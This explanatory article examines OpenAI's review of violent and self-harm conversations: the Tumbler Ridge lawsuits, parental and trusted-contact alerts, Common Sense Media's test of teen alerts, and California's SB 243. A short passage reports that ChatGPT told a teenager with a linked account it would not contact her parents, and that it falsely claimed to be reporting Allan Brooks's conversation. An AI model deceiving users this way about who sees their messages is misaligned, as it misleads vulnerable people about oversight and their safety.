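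Even a small shortage of staff soon causes delay. If 1,100 flagged accounts arrive each day and the team can assess 1,000, the backlog after a month is 3,000 accounts, and a newly flagged account waits three days. That delay is a problem when the threshold depends on imminent danger, because a person who might act within hours may have done so before a reviewer assesses the account. Sorting the queue by severity helps with direct threats such as the one in Florida. It helps less when a user describes violence without naming a victim, since software is likely to rank that conversation lower.

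The workload can also affect the decision. A reviewer with a long queue has an incentive to choose a ban, which takes a moment and closes the case, over a referral, which requires hours of further investigation and risks being wrong about a stranger. Kwon said that staff on these teams know they may have to make a decision they will "think about for the rest of their lives".

### The lawsuits and a legal duty to report

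Altman apologised to the people of Tumbler Ridge in April for not alerting the police. By November, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting, including one by the government of British Columbia. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, announced the province's suit in September and said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's conversations.

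OpenAI has asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all the cases. According to McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, the company argues that the First Amendment, the US guarantee of free speech, protects chatbot conversations as it protects books and video games. It also argues that it had no duty to warn anyone. The First Amendment argument concerns what ChatGPT wrote, so it seems less likely to cover the other complaint, that employees read about a danger and did not report it.

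Stacey bases his claim of a duty on a California case about psychotherapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient had told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman. The therapist alerted the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. Two months later, he killed her. The state's supreme court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people their patients threaten. Stacey argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

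The comparison is also weak because the victim in *Tarasoff* was one identifiable woman. That may be why OpenAI stresses that the messages never mentioned the school or the plaintiffs. On the other hand, a therapist hears a threat alone, while a dozen OpenAI employees discussed this one.

EconoTimes reports that on 3 December the judge allowed most of the messages to become public, except for specific guidance on weapons and explosives. The hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss the cases is due on 11 February 2027.

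Legislators could decide whether companies have a duty to report violent threats without waiting for the courts. OpenAI's commitments to Canada are voluntary. At the ministers' request, it agreed to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, and it offered to keep working with the government on its reporting criteria, but it still decides whom to report. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that Tumbler Ridge shows the risk of letting companies decide whether to report violent threats instead of requiring them to. He also objects that the only people who examine the safety systems profit from the product.

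US law already requires companies to report child exploitation material, as the Khaleej Times article notes. A similar rule for violence would be harder to write. Software can recognise a known illegal image by comparing it with a database, and the image is illegal whatever the sender intended, whereas a description of a shooting may come from a crime novel. A law would have to define which threats count, and a vague definition with heavy fines would push companies to report almost everything, leading to the false reports and silence described above.

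A duty that applies only to threats a company knows about could discourage companies from looking for them. OpenAI is in court partly because its staff reviewed the flagged conversations. A competitor that never searched its users' conversations would have had nothing to report and perhaps less legal risk. A workable law would therefore also have to require large services to search for threats, and protect companies that decide carefully and record their reasons, even if they turn out to be wrong.

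## Alerts to parents about teenagers' ChatGPT conversations

Since September 2025, OpenAI has also warned parents when a teenager's conversations suggest a risk of self-harm. It announced its plan for the alerts a week after the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself sued the company. At the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, OpenAI did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, citing privacy.

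### From a flag to a parent's phone

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes how ChatGPT's alerts to parents work. Either the parent or the teenager invites the other to link their ChatGPT accounts, and the other has to accept. Software then looks for signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of specially trained people reviews what it flags. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out.

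The alert contains no details of the conversation, and parents cannot read their teenager's chats by default. The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* (2025) notes that OpenAI did not specify who the reviewers were. OpenAI aims to send alerts within an hour. That is too slow for a teenager in immediate danger, so in the meantime much depends on whether ChatGPT's own reply directs the teenager to a crisis line or an adult.

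The software could send alerts by itself within seconds, but most of them would probably be mistaken. Suppose, as in the invented example of a review queue, that a classifier flags 900 of the 1,000 conversations that need attention, along with 9,990 harmless ones. Suppose also that a reviewer then approves alerts for 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms.

| | Software alone | Software and reviewer |
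|---|---|---|
| Justified alerts | 900 | 810 |
| Mistaken alerts | 9,990 | 500 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 62% |
| Recall | 90% | 81% |

The reviewer spares about 9,500 families a false alarm, but 90 more teenagers in danger go unreported and every alert arrives later. OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be mistaken and considers this better than not alerting parents.

### What changed in 2026

In May, OpenAI introduced a similar system for adults. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a user can name one adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that OpenAI may notify this person and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation. A trained reviewer checks every case before a notification goes out, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. The notification gives only the general reason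 and asks the contact to check in.

Adults therefore choose who can be alerted about them and learn beforehand that an alert may be sent. OpenAI's description of the parental alerts does not mention warning the teenager first.

OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) says that in July the company began notifying parents when it deactivates a linked teenager's account over violent threats. Before that, a family might never have learned of such a ban. The alert is sent after staff or software have decided to deactivate the account, so it requires no new judgement about the teenager's state of mind.

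On 18 August, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that it switches on automatically for users who give their age as 13 to 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI also promised alerts about eating disorders, which went live on 10 September. The alerts still work only for teenagers with a linked parent. O'Leary, OpenAI's policy chief, told Fortune (2026) that the product should be safe even without parental controls.

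### Common Sense Media's test

Common Sense Media, a US group that campaigns for children's safety online, published a test of these alerts on 7 October. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes how the group's research arm created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account before the first conversation. The testers divided the accounts among four invented teenagers:

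- Amara, 14, who lives with an abusive father and asks for help with planning suicide after a breakup
- Priya, 13, who has injured herself for years and wants to do it more severely
- Vivian, 17, who has been in residential treatment for an eating disorder and is restricting her food again
- Elise, 16, who purges up to twice a day and hides it from her family

Each character had a backstory, opening messages and instructions for how the conversation should get worse. The testers ran each character for under five minutes, 15 minutes, 30 minutes and 45 minutes, and two of them for an hour as well. Every conversation contained explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, so the institute expected an alert from each one, but it received none.

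Four alerts did arrive during a larger test, in which the institute sent ChatGPT thousands of prompts to see how it responds to teenagers. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance which of the mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline.

| Test | Prompts that called for a crisis resource | Alerts | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New accounts, four characters | Not counted, but every conversation was explicit | 0 | |
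| One 13-year-old's account before the August launch | 541 of 990 | 2 | Three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message |
| Another 13-year-old's account after the launch | 251 of 450 | 2 | Within the hour of testing on the topic |

One alert can cover a whole conversation, and parents would not want hundreds of emails. Many of the prompts also concerned conditions such as mania or substance use, which the alerts were not meant to cover. The results therefore don't show that OpenAI missed 539 of 541 alerts. The new accounts provide a clearer result because each represented a separate teenager whose parent should have been alerted.

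Alerts came faster after the launch. In November 2025, Common Sense Media had found that alerts took at least 24 hours, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. But neither of the two later alerts gave the time of the conversation, and no more came as the testers kept writing about the same subjects. The institute contrasts this with mental-health apps for teenagers, where similar messages led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

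In at least one conversation, ChatGPT also told a teenager with a linked account that it would not contact her parents. This misled her about who might read her messages, just as ChatGPT's false claim to be reporting Allan Brooks's conversation misled him.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesman Eric Porterfield told NPR (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026) that linking takes several hours to take effect and that the researchers "didn't wait long enough". The institute checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than the roughly three hours required, and others for longer. It stood by its conclusion because none of the accounts had produced an alert.

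The objection affects the estimate of recall. If all 13 accounts were valid and independent, the absence of alerts means recall is no more than about 21%, by the formula behind the rule of three. If only five had been linked long enough, recall could be as high as 45%. The institute does not say how many had been. The accounts also shared four scripts, so a fault that affected one of Amara's conversations probably affected the others.

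OpenAI's explanation is not entirely reassuring for parents either, because the company added the three-hour requirement to its help pages only after it had seen the institute's draft. Before then, a mother who linked the accounts because she was worried about her son would have had no way of knowing that the alerts didn't work yet.

The institute's own explanation is that alerts depend on weeks of worrying conversations, not on how serious a single one is. This is possible, but there is little evidence for it. The institute dates its suicide alert to 28 August, three days after its post-launch tests began, so that account may not have had weeks of such conversations. The August and September alerts also came from a paid account, while the accounts without alerts were free. A fairer comparison would use accounts of the same type, all linked for a day, half with a few weeks of ordinary homework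 questions and half with a few weeks of sensitive ones.

### What outsiders can measure

OpenAI can't calculate recall, the share of conversations warranting an alert that lead to one, from its own review queue. Outsiders who write the test conversations themselves know which ones should lead to an alert, so they can count how many did.

Such a test covers the whole process. If the software flags 80% of serious conversations, reviewers approve 80% of those and 95% of the messages reach the parent in time, the parent hears about 61% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95). Outsiders see only the final figure, but OpenAI could look up the institute's accounts and find out whether the software missed the conversations, a reviewer dismissed them or the link was inactive. That would be more informative than a general objection to the method.

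The test of alerts provides little evidence about how often alerts would be false alarms. The institute does not report including any harmless conversations, such as one about a pupil's essay on *Romeo and Juliet*, so a system that alerted parents about every conversation would have passed. False alarms are a realistic concern because, in the larger test, ChatGPT suggested a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, although the experts thought none of them called for one.

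Test accounts can also produce different results from real teenagers' accounts. A real teenager might mention suicide once, in slang, between two questions about chemistry, which would be harder to detect than the testers' explicit messages. But reviewers may find it easier to judge someone whose earlier chats they can read, and may suspect a prank or a test when a new account opens with a crisis. All of the institute's accounts were based in the San Francisco Bay Area, so the results might differ in other languages.

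The testers had mixed incentives. The Youth AI Safety Institute discloses in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* that it gets some of its money from makers of the products it evaluates. Common Sense Media also advised OpenAI on the 2025 controls and praised them as a good starting point. Neither fact is an obvious reason to exaggerate the failures, though a campaign group gets more attention for a bad result than for a good one.

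### The missing figures

OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT on the same day as the test. Teenagers use the chatbot for under 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without stopping, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters article, reports that nearly half of those who saw a reminder to take a break paused or left within five minutes. Neither article gives figures for alerts.

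When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how many families had linked their accounts, how long alerts take and how often the system fails to send one. Josh Golin, a children's advocate quoted by Engadget, wanted to know how many chats OpenAI flags and reviews each day, how many people do this and how long they spend on each chat.

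The number of linked accounts may matter as much as the quality of the review. If a quarter of teenagers have linked accounts and the system catches 60% of serious cases among them, parents hear about only 15% of all serious cases. Perfect detection would raise that to 25%. Teenagers who register as adults are particularly hard to reach. The institute's testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and said in the chats that they were 13 and in middle school. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen version.

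OpenAI could also ask parents afterwards whether an alert was justified. Their answers would be imperfect, since a teenager may deny everything, but they would provide an independent check on the reviewers.

### What California's SB 243 requires

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. The law defines these as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. This definition may well cover ChatGPT, although OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is a general tool.

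Operators must have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish its details on their websites. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

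From July 2027, operators must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The count will be hard to interpret, because a company that misses half of its suicidal users will report fewer referrals than one that finds them all. The institute's results suggest that this problem is real. After the August launch, ChatGPT named a hotline in 77% of its replies to prompts about suicide and self-harm that called for a crisis resource, down from 88%.

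SB 243 requires neither an alert to parents nor a human reviewer. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a protocol and crisis referrals but no human reviewer either. Vermont's H.816 requires a professional to approve mental-health advice to a patient, but not alerts to parents. OpenAI's human review of alerts therefore appears to be voluntary, and the company could probably replace the reviewers with software without breaking these laws.

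### Missed and mistaken alerts

A missed alert can lead to a death that a parent could have prevented by staying with the teenager, removing something dangerous or calling a doctor. A false alarm usually leads to an awkward conversation, but it can also make a teenager unwilling to write about her feelings anywhere an adult might find out. Parents who receive several false alarms may ignore the next alert.

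If a missed alert does 20 times as much harm as a mistaken one, a reviewer should alert parents whenever the chance of real danger exceeds about 5%. If a missed alert does only four times as much harm, the threshold is 20%. Nobody can calculate the real ratio, but for most families it is probably high enough to support OpenAI's preference for alerting parents when in doubt.

This reasoning assumes that a correct alert helps, which may be false if the parent is part of the danger. Amara, the invented 14-year-old, told ChatGPT that her father would kill her if it contacted him. The institute counted the missing alert as a failure, but an alert to this father might have made things worse. A human reviewer can notice a statement like hers and hold the alert back. OpenAI's announcements do not explain what reviewers should do then, and doing nothing more would leave a suicidal girl without help.

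Linking accounts requires the teenager's consent, which protects some of these teenagers because they can refuse. But a controlling parent can insist, and OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager later removes the link, so unlinking risks the confrontation the teenager wants to avoid.

OpenAI could let teenagers name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, much as adults can name a trusted contact. Reviewers could alert that person instead of a parent when a conversation suggests that the teenager is unsafe at home. Parents would have to be prevented from seeing or changing the choice, which many would dislike, and OpenAI would need a way to check that the second adult is not a stranger the teenager met online.
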